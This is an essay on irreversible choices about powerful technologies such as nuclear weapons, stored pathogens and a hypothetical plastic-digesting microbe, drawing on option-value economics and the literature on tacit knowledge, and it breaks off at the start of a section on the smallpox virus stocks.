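# Destroy it or lock it away: irreversible decisions about powerful technology and the value of being able to reverse them

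## The choice between using, storing and destroying, and what makes it irreversible

A decision is irreversible if the people who make it cannot return to the position they were in before. Many powerful technologies involve such decisions, which are hardest when nobody yet knows whether the technology will do more good than harm. States face them over nuclear weapons, laboratories over stocks of dangerous viruses, and energy ministries over reactors whose waste stays hazardous for thousands of years. Much of the theory comes from environmental economics and law, where the usual examples are cutting down a forest and driving a species to extinction.

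A group that holds such a technology has three basic choices: to use it, to store it intact but out of use, or to destroy it and make it permanently unavailable. Storage requires a custodian, meaning the person, body or state that holds the technology and controls access to it. Storage also carries a risk of escape, which here means any loss of control over the stored technology, whether by accident, theft or unauthorised use.

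Suppose a research consortium has bred a microbe that digests plastic. The microbe might clear away much of the waste at sea if released there, but it might also spread to cables, pipes and hospital equipment. The consortium can release the microbe, keep it in a guarded freezer, or incinerate every culture.

People usually compare such choices by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An act with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 40 has an expected value of 30. But a consortium that counts only the immediate outcomes will overlook that freezing a microbe lets it decide again next year, perhaps with better information. Economists call the expected value of having that later choice its option value.

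Whether destruction is irreversible depends on what the consortium destroys. A technology has several parts, and a decision can affect some of them and miss the rest: the object itself, such as the frozen cultures or a nuclear warhead; the material people make it from, such as enriched uranium; the written knowledge, in drawings, data, instructions and computer programs; and the people who know how to do the work. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds, for nuclear weapons, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site and institutions able to run a large construction project. Incinerating the cultures removes only the object. If the notebooks survive and the team stays together, the consortium may be able to recreate its microbe within a few years, so incineration would be closer to expensive storage than to irreversible destruction.

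### What it costs to go back

A usable definition of reversibility comes from an unlikely place, a discussion of strategy for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The movement was small and had no party allegiance, and it could grow or take sides in politics much more easily than it could shrink again or shed a partisan name. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, compared its position to that of someone holding a white cloth, who can dye it black at any time but will struggle to make it white again. They defined the reversibility of leaving a state A for a state B as the inverse of the direct cost of returning:

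reversibility of leaving A for B = 1 ÷ (direct cost of getting from B back to A)

If breeding the microbe again would cost 50 million euros, incinerating it has a reversibility of one 50-millionth. If it would cost 5 million, incineration is ten times as reversible. These figures mean little on their own but are useful for comparing decisions. If a decision cannot be undone, the cost of reversing it is infinite and its reversibility is zero.

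Schubert and Garfinkel's "direct" cost covers the return itself and leaves out whatever the group forgoes by being in the wrong state in the meantime. In their example of a national park that developers have built over, the direct cost includes demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax that the displaced businesses would have paid.

That is a reasonable way to separate the two quantities, but for a technology, the one left out can be the larger. If re-breeding the microbe were cheap but took ten years, incineration would count as easy to reverse under the definition, yet a consortium that changed its mind would lose a decade of use it could never recover. Anyone who applies the definition to a medicine or a defence against disease should therefore ask how long reversal would take as well as what it would cost.

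Reversibility is also harder to measure when the return is uncertain. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the consortium could re-breed the microbe for 50 million euros, and a one in ten chance that it never could. The expected cost of return is then infinite, because even a small chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite. By that measure, the decision is no more reversible than a loss that is certain to be permanent. Averaging the reversibilities instead gives nine tenths of the original figure, as though the chance of permanent loss hardly mattered. Neither answer is much help in making the decision, so it seems better to state the cost of return and the chance of success separately. Schubert and Garfinkel conclude from this kind of uncertainty that when a path may turn out to be highly irreversible, a group has some reason to wait until it has a firmer estimate of the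 cost of return.

Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2023), argued in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that irreversibility is a matter of degree. He thought that people who appeal to it often treat it as a property that a decision either has or lacks. This is more a reminder than a correction, since the inverse of a cost already comes in degrees, and Aird himself found his points in the earlier piece when he reread it. He adds more by distinguishing two ways an act's effects can end. They may fade once people stop sustaining them, or people may actively undo them, and he expected fading to be more important in most cases. For example, if organisers bring an issue to politicians' attention, then decide that this was a mistake and stop, other business may push the issue off the agenda without further effort from them.

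A definition that considers only how hard it is to actively undo a decision leaves out effects that fade on their own. Releasing a microbe that dies out in cold water within a season is far easier to recover from than releasing one that reproduces there, even if nobody could remove either from the sea. Aird also measures effects against what would have happened anyway. If a rival laboratory is about five years from making the same microbe, the consequences of the consortium's decision, either way, shrink as those five years pass. Destroying something is likewise a smaller step when somebody else is about to make it again, and it achieves less for the same reason.

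### Stopping a technology and undoing its effects

These definitions fit a single decision that moves a group from one state to another. But using a technology usually involves a long series of decisions, each building on the last. For such cases, Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, considers a technology reversible if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo the undesirable outcomes it has already had. These outcomes include institutions and ways of thinking as well as physical damage.

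A decision can meet one condition without meeting another. If the consortium had released its microbe and regretted it, it could have stopped the releases and burned the remaining cultures. That would have met the condition about stopping but done nothing about the damage to plastic pipes. Burning the cultures might even have made the repair harder, if researchers needed them to find something that kills the microbe.

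Bergen drew his conditions from a comparison of the early history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. The Indian case shows how hard it can be to stop developing a technology even when it has delivered rather little. In 1954 Homi Bhabha, who led the country's programme, proposed a plan in three phases. Heavy-water reactors would produce electricity and plutonium, fast breeder reactors would burn that plutonium, and later reactors would run on thorium, which India has much more of than uranium. When Bergen wrote, the plan still guided Indian policy, although nuclear power supplied only about 4 per cent of the country's electricity. He gives several reasons why it lasted. Each phase produced fuel for the next, so stopping halfway would waste the earlier work. The commission in charge answered directly to the prime minister, and secrecy kept information from critics. The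 programme also stood for national independence, so opposing it looked like opposing independence itself.

France reversed its choice of reactor but not its choice of nuclear energy. Its atomic energy commission had developed a French gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor that could also serve military purposes. The state electricity company cared more about the price of electricity, and by the end of the 1960s it had secured the adoption of the pressurised water reactor instead. France thus gave up a technology in which it had invested money and a good deal of pride. Nuclear power still went on to provide more than three quarters of the country's electricity, and the commission and its subsidiaries kept control of mining and reprocessing.

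Bergen's hardest case for the condition about undoing outcomes is radioactive waste. He concludes that burying it deep underground, the method most experts favour, cannot count as reversible. So many policies and institutions have formed around burial that it would be difficult to stop. Burial also contains the waste without reducing its radioactivity, and later generations who discovered a way to neutralise it would have trouble getting at it. Storage keeps people's choices open only if they can reopen the store without undue difficulty.

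These cases reflect a problem that the British writer David Collingridge described in 1980 and that Bergen takes up. People can change a technology most easily early on, when they know least about what it will do. By the time they know, it is built into other systems and hard to change. This gives a group with an unused system a reason to learn what it can before using it, though some effects show up only in use.

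### Irreversible in what sense

People also use the word "irreversible" in different senses. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks what sort of thing each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. The last question is also useful when someone calls a decision about technology irreversible. "We could never get the cultures back" may be a statement about biology, or it may mean that nobody would think recovering them worth what it would take, which includes a judgement about their value that others can dispute.

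The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July elsewhere. A permanent loss may also be unimportant, as when someone loses their wisdom teeth. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two things in mind. One is the loss of flexibility while knowledge is still growing, which makes it sensible to give something up to keep a choice open. The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species of tiger, which people do not value on the same scale as money. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both ideas to medicine and public health.

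When most technologies are destroyed, the loss is one of flexibility, because people value a tool for what it can do and another tool with the same powers would serve them as well. Destroying a living organism, or the last specimen of anything, may also mean losing something that no substitute could replace. In that case, calculating its possible uses leaves out part of what troubles the people who want to keep it.

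Sunstein's most useful warning is that every option tends to carry irreversible losses. A country that delays cutting its greenhouse gas emissions adds gas that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. A country that cuts them quickly cannot recover the capital it puts into new equipment, and if it turns to nuclear power it takes on other lasting risks. The consortium is in the same position. Releasing the microbe may permanently change the sea, and incinerating it may lose it permanently. Keeping the cultures frozen also allows irreversible harm, because waste keeps accumulating in the meantime. The consortium therefore has to compare the size and likelihood of these losses before it can reject an option for being irreversible.

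### Destroying a technology whose knowledge survives

The common view is that nobody can permanently destroy nuclear weapons, because even if states dismantle every warhead, the knowledge and ability to build new ones will remain. A group of American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputed this. Their argument rests on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully put into words and perhaps nobody could. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which children learn by being shown and by trying, because adults who can ride cannot write down how they do it. Libraries preserve explicit knowledge, but tacit knowledge passes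 from person to person and decays if nobody practises the skill.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if states stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for a long time, say two generations, the last experienced designers would die without successors. A later government would inherit diagrams and instructions but nobody who knew how to fill the gaps in them, so it would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it. The world would then have uninvented nuclear weapons, in what they call a qualified sense.

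MacKenzie and Spinardi offer three bodies of evidence, which MacKenzie (1996) reprints with minor changes in *Knowing Machines*. One is the history of the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. By the spring of 1943 physicists had the basic idea of such a bomb and much of the nuclear physics, and many of them thought the rest would be easy once the laboratory had enough uranium or plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had written a year earlier that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on problems of metallurgy, explosives, electronics and measurement that the physicists had hardly considered. In their summary for The Independent,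 MacKenzie and Spinardi judged that technological skill had mattered as much as knowledge of nuclear physics.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but the interviewees still described their trade as an art. The programs rested on approximations, and designers considered a prediction fairly good if the explosion in a test came within 25 per cent of it. Knowing which approximations to trust took judgement, which newcomers developed by working beside older colleagues. They needed five years to become useful and ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write down what he knew in a secret textbook but gave up. Production depended on similar skills. Each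 month, designers at one laboratory reviewed 150 to 200 reports of nicked or scratched parts for each weapon system and decided case by case whether the flaw mattered.

The remaining evidence is how nuclear weapons spread, which suggests that a state with the right material and a detailed description still could not simply copy the bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a courier for the Soviet Union an account of the plutonium bomb with a detailed diagram. The Soviet and British programmes both set out to reproduce an American design, but by MacKenzie and Spinardi's account both ended up doing something more like inventing it again.

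The Los Alamos history is good evidence that physics alone does not make a bomb, but much of what the laboratory had to find out was explicit knowledge that nobody had yet. In 1944, for example, it discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples made earlier, and had to abandon one of its designs. A second attempt would take less effort than the first because its builders could read about such findings, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that much of the explicit knowledge is now irrevocably public.

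The two sociologists of science acknowledge a different weakness in the interviews. Some of the designers were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to say that only experience gained from testing could keep the weapons reliable. They had also spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons, whose performance was sensitive to small changes. Larger, simpler designs are less sensitive, and one would be enough for a government that wanted any bomb at all.

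MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons why the implications may be limited even if they are right. Unlike the first builders, later builders would know that the task is feasible and roughly how hard it is. They could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and from conventional weapons. And nobody can rule out an easier route to a crude weapon.

Officials at the Livermore laboratory in the United States wanted to know whether a small country could design a nuclear bomb on its own, so they gave the task to three young physicists chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the three produced a design using only unclassified material. This seriously weakens the view that the design itself could be lost. It counts less against the claim that the ability to build a bomb could be lost, since the physicists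 worked on paper and nobody had to cast the metal or assemble the parts.

Others think the dispute about forgetting is beside the point. The opinion piece *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, in Common Dreams, observes that societies drop technologies without losing the knowledge of them. Edward Teller, who helped to design the hydrogen bomb, wanted to use such bombs to melt Arctic ice and dig harbours, an idea that is still known but that nobody acts on. *Wasting Assets*, in the London Review of Books, likewise treats nuclear weapons as an ordinary technology that can become obsolete. This argument has some merit, but the harbour example makes it look stronger than it is. A country loses nothing to its neighbours by declining to dig with bombs, but it may believe that it would lose a great deal by going without nuclear weapons, and it would then have a motive to rebuild them despite the cost.

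MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that deliberate uninvention would have to cover more than designers' skills. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes this broader view, treating a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings. He argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as each of these breaks down. Unlike most writers on the environment, Ritchie wants irreversibility and looks for ways to increase it.

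Some technologies are probably very hard to recover after they are destroyed, but recovery is seldom impossible. The loss of tacit knowledge can make it much harder, but that loss is slow, because a government that orders warheads dismantled and papers burned cannot also order people to forget their skills. It can only refrain from training successors and hope that later governments and other countries do the same.

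### The asymmetry between storing and destroying

The same decay threatens those who would rather keep a technology in reserve. Gusterson (2005) found that after nuclear testing ended, American laboratories were trying to train scientists to look after weapons they could not test, and teams feared the effect of replacing even an old glue. The weapons also change in storage, as materials corrode and radioactive components decay. A custodian who keeps the object but lets the experts go may find after some decades that it is still easy to destroy but no longer easy to use. Aird makes the general point that "we can still do it later" is a matter of degree, like reversibility.

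Even with that qualification, destroying is harder to reverse than storing. The consortium can destroy its frozen microbe in an afternoon for the price of running an incinerator. Recreating it would cost 50 million euros if the notes and the team are still there, more if they are not, and may be impossible. In terms of the definition, storing keeps the consortium in the state that is cheap to leave but expensive to return to. A group that stores its system and later finds this was a mistake can usually still destroy it, though it will have paid for the storage and risked an escape in the meantime, whereas a group that destroys its system by mistake may be unable to get it back.

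The question of destruction therefore comes up mostly for those who have so far decided against it. Schubert and Garfinkel note this selection effect for hard-to-reverse decisions in general. They add that if a group has repeated opportunities to take such a decision, and the chance that it does so never falls below some fixed level above zero, it will almost certainly take it eventually. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that whoever is in charge will vote to incinerate the cultures, the chance that the cultures survive fifty years is about 36 per cent, and the chance that they survive a hundred is about 13 per cent. The risk accumulates even if the case for destruction never gets any better, because those who want to keep the microbe have to win every vote, while those who want to destroy it need to win only one.

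Destroying the microbe may still be the right choice. Schubert and Garfinkel say that a large enough difference in expected value can outweigh any concern about reversibility, and a sufficiently dangerous microbe might be such a case. Storage also preserves the option to destroy the microbe only while the custodian keeps control of it. Once a thief has taken a culture, or one has leaked into the harbour, incinerating what is left in the freezer no longer makes the microbe unavailable.

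## What an open option is worth

Storage requires guards and freezers and carries a risk of theft, so the consortium needs to know how much it gains by keeping its choice open. Economists have studied that question since the 1960s, mostly for decisions about parks, forests and factories. They have used the term "option value" for several different things, so anyone who sees a figure for it should first check what it measures.

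### Where the idea comes from

In 1964 the American economist Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people may pay to keep a park open even if they will probably never visit it. Later economists defined option value as the most a person would pay now to keep the park available, minus the benefit that person can expect on average from visiting it. The two amounts differ when people dislike risk. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that option value can be negative as well as positive.

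Ten years after Weisbrod, economists found a reason to keep options open that applies even to people who do not mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in work of the same year, considered irreversible projects, such as clearing an old forest. A planner who compares only the average benefits of clearing the forest with those of keeping it for ever overlooks the chance to decide next year, when biologists may have found out what lives there. Economists call the gain from learning before acting quasi-option value, and it exists only while the planner can still change the first decision. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such projects to some extent.

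In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought a related idea from finance to a wide audience. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the firm's option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of building.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows how the ideas of 1974 and 1994 differ, though many writers treat them as the same. Quasi-option value, the 1974 idea, is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the 1994 idea, is what waiting adds, including the value of learning, compared with the best final decision that person could make today. The terms are not always used this way, and the OECD chapter uses "quasi-option value" for a quantity much closer to Dixit and Pindyck's. A group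 choosing whether to store a technology needs to know what waiting adds, which is Dixit and Pindyck's value.

### The calculation

Option value in this sense is the expected value of the best later choice made with the new information, minus the value of the best choice made without it. In symbols:

option value = E[ max over d of E( v(d, θ) | s ) ] − max over d of E[ v(d, θ) ]

Here d is a decision, θ is the unknown truth about the technology, s is what the group learns about it, v is the value of the result, and E stands for expected value. The term before the minus sign is the expected value if the group learns s before choosing, and the term after it is the expected value if the group has to choose based only on the average prospects. The formula assumes that waiting causes no loss.

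Suppose that the consortium's microbe is beneficial with a probability of 0.3, and that releasing it would then be worth +100 on some scale that counts money, clean water and damage together. With a probability of 0.7 it is harmful, and releasing it would be worth −200. Incinerating the cultures is worth 0 in either case. If the consortium stores the microbe until it knows the truth, it will release a beneficial one and incinerate a harmful one. The expected values are:

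release now: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−200) = −110

destroy now: 0

store, learn, then decide: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

Without new information, the best choice is destruction, so the option value is 30 − 0 = 30. In seven cases out of ten, the consortium will pay for storage and then burn the cultures anyway. All of the value comes from the other three, in which immediate destruction would have burned something useful.

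Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, offer another way to interpret the same number. They call an action brittle if its result falls far short, on average, of what the decision maker would have achieved with hindsight. Destroying the microbe has a 0.3 probability of being a mistake that forgoes 100, so its brittleness is 30. Releasing it has a 0.7 probability of being a mistake that loses 200, so its brittleness is 140. They also prove that the least brittle action is always the one with the highest expected value. A group that has calculated its expected values correctly therefore has no reason to add a bonus for flexibility.

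People also double-count option value when they estimate what a forest is worth and then add a sum for keeping the option open. The OECD chapter warns against this, citing the environmental economist Myrick Freeman, who described quasi-option value as the benefit of a better way of deciding. In the microbe example, storage is worth 30. Adding an option value of 30 to get 60 would be wrong, because the value of storage already includes it.

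The option's value also depends on how unsure the consortium is. If it gave the microbe only a 1 per cent chance of being beneficial, the option would be worth 1. With these payoffs, the value peaks at about 67, when the chance is two thirds and releasing and destroying look equally good. Above that, the consortium would release the microbe if it had to choose today, so learning is valuable because it might prevent a harmful release. The option is worth 20 at 90 per cent and nothing at 100 per cent.

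The 90 per cent case also shows why Traeger's distinction matters. Releasing the microbe at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. Suppose that delay reduces the value of any outcome to 70 per cent of its present worth. If the consortium waits and learns the truth, it can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63. If it waited, learned nothing and released the microbe anyway, it could expect 0.7 × 70 = 49. The quasi-option value is the difference, 14. But 63 is less than 70, so the consortium should not wait, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is zero. If told only that the quasi-option value is positive, the consortium might well delay the release by mistake.

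### Imperfect tests, escapes and rebuilding

Research seldom settles a question completely. Suppose that after ten years the consortium gets the result of a test that is right with probability a, whether the microbe is beneficial or harmful. It releases the microbe after a favourable result and destroys it after an unfavourable one. It then correctly releases a beneficial microbe with a probability of 0.3a and wrongly releases a harmful one with a probability of 0.7(1 − a), so storage is worth

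0.3a × 100 − 0.7(1 − a) × 200 = 170a − 140

If the test is 90 per cent accurate, storage is worth 13, less than half of its value with a perfect test. If accuracy is below about 82 per cent, releasing the microbe after a favourable result would do more harm than good on average. A sensible consortium would then destroy the microbe whatever the result, so storage is worth nothing. Release is worthwhile only if the microbe is at least two-thirds likely to be beneficial, and a favourable result from such a weak test cannot raise the estimate that far from 0.3.

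The size of the possible harm matters a great deal to the value of storage unless the test is perfect, in which case the consortium never releases a harmful microbe. If the harm from a release were 2,000 instead of 200, an imperfect test would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time before storage was worth anything. This is awkward for the people most inclined to store a technology until they understand it better, because the more harm it could do, the better they will have to understand it before waiting benefits them.

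Next come the costs of keeping the microbe. Let ten years of storage cost 2. Let an escape during that time cost 1,000, on top of anything the consortium decides later. An escape could well be worse than a release that the consortium came to regret, because the consortium would release the microbe far out at sea, and a thief might put it into a city's pipes. With a perfect test, storage brings 30 − 2 = 28 before the consortium allows for escape. It stops paying when the chance of an escape within ten years reaches 28 in 1,000, or about 0.28 per cent a year. A worse test lowers the risk that the consortium can accept:

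| Accuracy of the test | Value of storage before costs | Highest acceptable risk of escape per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0.28% |
| 95% | 21.5 | 0.20% |
| 90% | 13 | 0.11% |
| 85% | 4.5 | 0.025% |
| 80% | 0 | none |

A yearly risk of 0.28 per cent is about one escape in 350 years. Watching one freezer for ten years would not show whether its risk is above or below that, so the consortium would have to rely on the record of similar stores and on judgement.

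The calculation so far assumes that destruction is final. Suppose instead that the consortium could rebuild the microbe for 12, and could learn whether it is beneficial without having it, say from the consortium's notes and related strains. It could then incinerate the cultures now and rebuild the microbe only if it proved beneficial. That plan is worth 0.3 × (100 − 12) = 26.4, so storage adds only 3.6. Subtracting the storage cost of 2 leaves 1.6 to cover the expected harm from an escape, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 0.016 per cent a year, or one escape in some 6,000 years.

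The 3.6 is the cost of rebuilding multiplied by the chance that the consortium will want to rebuild. Storage therefore adds most when destruction is hard to reverse. The assumption about learning also matters. If the consortium had to rebuild the microbe before studying it, it would pay the 12 in every case instead of in three cases out of ten. Destruction would then leave an option worth 30 − 12 = 18, and storage would add 12. A group should find out which parts of its research need the stored material before asking how dangerous it is to store.

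### When waiting pays

The argument for storage depends on several assumptions, the most basic of which is that someone will learn something. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the simple models, knowledge arrives as time passes, just as a product's future price becomes known. Knowledge about a frozen microbe arrives only if someone pays for research, so a consortium that locks its cultures away and disbands the laboratory gives up the research that made storage worthwhile.

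What the group learns must also be able to change what it does. Results that come after the decision or are too weak to overturn it are useless. Someone must still be able to act on the results, too. If there is only an even chance that in ten years anybody will have the skill and authority to release the microbe, the option is worth 15 instead of 30. A treaty that forbade release whatever the research found would make the option worthless.

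Finally, the advantages of waiting must outweigh the disadvantages. The disadvantages include the cost of storage, the risk of escape, and benefits that are delayed or lost. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit of 30 in ten years is worth about 22 today.

Calculation also cannot remove the difficulty posed by uncertainties that have not occurred to anyone, which Chávez and Shachter distinguish from those a decision maker has already named. In their example, a planner has to get a group of missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. The planner allows for the cannibals, and perhaps for a broken oar or a thunderstorm, but then the boat springs a leak. A plan can be flexible only towards possibilities that somebody has thought of, though Chávez and Shachter hope that how it handles those gives some clue to how it would handle the rest.

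The consortium has named one uncertainty, whether releasing the microbe would do more good than harm. The microbe may also have a medical use that nobody has imagined, and people who want to keep things often appeal to such possibilities. Destroying it would indeed give up the unknown uses along with the known ones. However, a stored microbe may also be dangerous in ways that nobody has imagined, so the possibility of unknown uses is a weak reason to keep it unless there is some reason to expect more pleasant surprises than unpleasant ones.

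There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. According to the OECD chapter, a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggests the value can be large. The researchers estimated that people would pay less for an improvement now because it meant giving up a year in which to learn more about it, and that this reduction was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and it measured what people said they would pay, which may differ from what the chance to learn was worth to them.

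### The irreversibility effect and its exceptions

Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that someone who expects to learn more should now choose an option that is easier to undo than they would if they expected to learn nothing. This became known as the irreversibility effect. In the microbe example, the consortium should keep the cultures if a good test is coming, but might as well burn them if it expects no new information.

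If a group must choose between using, storing and destroying a technology, and use and destruction are both final, later knowledge cannot make either of those two more valuable, because nothing remains to decide. It can make storage more valuable, and never less valuable to a group that chooses well, since such a group can ignore what it has learned. Traeger's proof that quasi-option value is never negative rests on the same reasoning.

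Most decisions about technology are matters of degree. Governments choose how much carbon dioxide to let industry emit, and a consortium might release a little of its microbe each year while the research goes on. The early decision then affects how well off people will be later, as well as which choices they will have. In 1980 Larry Epstein set out a general condition for such cases. Better information spreads out the beliefs a person may come to hold without changing their average. A consortium that now puts the chance of benefit at 0.3 and expects a very good test can expect to end up close to 0 or 1. One more unit of activity today changes the value of the future by an amount that depends on this later belief. Under Epstein's condition, if the graph of that amount against belief is concave (bends downwards), spreading out the beliefs lowers the average change, and the person should do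 less today. If the graph bends upwards, the person should do more.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what this means for a good that may turn out to be poisonous. People consume an amount c₁ of it today and c₂ tomorrow. Each unit does an unknown amount of damage x, which people suffer tomorrow, and a fraction δ of what they consumed today is still toxic by then. They want to make

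u(c₁) + E[ v( c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂) ) ]

as large as possible, where u and v measure their satisfaction today and tomorrow. Scientists will report on x before people choose c₂. The question is whether people should consume less today because the report is coming.

If people wait for the report before making sacrifices, they can match them to the real danger, which favours carrying on for now. But people who plan to adjust will consume much more tomorrow if the news is good, so, seen from today, they face a larger risk tomorrow. Cautious people prepare for a larger risk by holding back in advance.

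Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice as large as absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much an uncertain future makes them save. In one family of preferences that economists often use, a single number γ determines both. At consumption level w, risk aversion is γ/w and prudence is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same extra satisfaction. People with a higher γ should respond to the promise of better science by consuming more of the possibly harmful good today, contrary to what most people would expect. Gollier and colleagues describe the conditions that favour early prevention as quite restrictive but plausible. They also found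 much the same result with or without a constraint that makes consumption irreversible.

Another exception arises when caution itself is hard to undo. Sunstein noted that a country can't easily recover the capital it spends on cutting emissions. According to Gollier and colleagues, Charles Kolstad made the same point in 1996 about pollution-control equipment. The prospect of learning more is then a reason to delay both polluting and buying the equipment, and we can tell which reason is stronger only from the figures.

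De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, asked how often expecting information justifies consuming less early on. Someone who expects information has the same aim as someone who does not, plus the value the information will have once the early decision is made. If that value falls as early consumption rises, the person who expects information should consume less. This is difficult to check because it means subtracting one upward-bending function from another, and the result may bend either way. De Lara found a condition on preferences that guarantees the effect for every possible source of information, and concluded that only a restricted class of preferences seems to satisfy it.

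Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list irreversibility as one of several grounds for precaution, along with the response to future risk just described and a dislike of unknown probabilities. They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic producers from competition.

These exceptions do little to weaken the case for a freezer, because the consortium either keeps the cultures or does not. They matter more for a technology that people already use on a small scale. Expecting to know more soon is not enough reason for them to use it less in the meantime, and sometimes a limited trial is the only way to learn anything.

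### When better information makes disaster more likely

The calculations so far assume that information cannot hurt the people who receive it. Kirk (2026) claims in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* that it can hurt them when failure is permanent.

In Kirk's model, several players act in rounds. A hidden state, such as the soundness of a bank, changes over time, partly in response to their actions. If it enters a failure region, it stays there and everyone gets nothing from then on. The players see only noisy signals of the state, and they choose how noisy the signals will be before the first round. They draw correct conclusions from what they see, and they cannot secretly buy better information.

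The claim also requires players to switch abruptly, at some threshold in their beliefs, from an action that cannot cause failure to one that may well cause it. For example, depositors may leave their money in a bank until their confidence in it drops below some level, and then all withdraw. If their confidence starts slightly above that level, vague news leaves it there and the bank survives. Precise news changes their confidence more and sometimes pushes it below that level, causing the bank to fail permanently.

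Kirk calls an outcome viable if the chance of failure within any fixed number of rounds falls to zero as the basic noise in the signals disappears. He claims that when such a threshold exists, full transparency gives the lowest chance of survival. He also claims that some games have no viable equilibrium under full transparency but do have one when the signals are vague enough. He concludes that players who can choose will choose some vagueness.

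The proofs do not seem to establish this. The general argument needs the graph of the chance of survival against belief to bend downwards at the threshold, but Kirk derives a slope that increases there, so the graph bends upwards. In his illustrative game, his own formula implies that the chance of failure in the profitable state approaches 0 as signals become perfect, but he gives it as 1. The players in that game also gain nothing by withdrawing and lose nothing by staying, so staying whatever they observe appears to be an equilibrium even when the signals are perfect. The bank example is also limited, because depositors whose confidence starts just below the threshold will withdraw if they hear nothing, and precise news might persuade them to stay.

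The microbe example shows that the idea still has some merit. Without a test, a consortium that puts the chance of benefit at 0.3 never releases the microbe, so the chance of a harmful release is zero. If the consortium has a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, it releases the microbe after every favourable result. The chance of a harmful release then rises to 7 per cent, and the expected value of storage rises from 0 to 13. Whether the test has made things worse therefore depends on whether the consortium considers only the risk of disaster, as under Kirk's criterion of viability, or also what it might gain.

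Information can also lower the expected value if the people who receive it act on the wrong threshold. Releasing the microbe is worthwhile only when the chance of benefit is above two thirds. Suppose that whoever holds the cultures in ten years' time will release them as soon as benefit looks more likely than harm. A favourable result from a test that is right 75 per cent of the time raises the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.56, so they release the microbe. Storage then has an expected value of −12.5, and the consortium would have done better to burn the cultures at the start. A test that was right only 65 per cent of the time would avoid this loss, because even a favourable result would leave the estimate below a half and the microbe in the freezer.

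## The smallpox virus stocks

Governments have faced a real version of the consortium's problem since 1980. Smallpox killed between a quarter and a third of the people it infected and left many survivors scarred or blind (Tanne, 2005, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*). On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated. The virus that causes it, variola, survived in laboratory freezers. Research was the only use anyone openly proposed for the virus, and it requires a stored supply, so states had to choose between storing the virus and destroying it.

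In 1978, after smallpox had disappeared from everywhere else, the virus escaped at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, and a medical photographer caught it and died. Laboratories in other countries then destroyed their samples or sent them away. Since 1984, WHO has authorised only two custodians: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, a US government agency, and a Russian state laboratory, now VECTOR at Koltsovo in Siberia.

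### From a fixed date to no date

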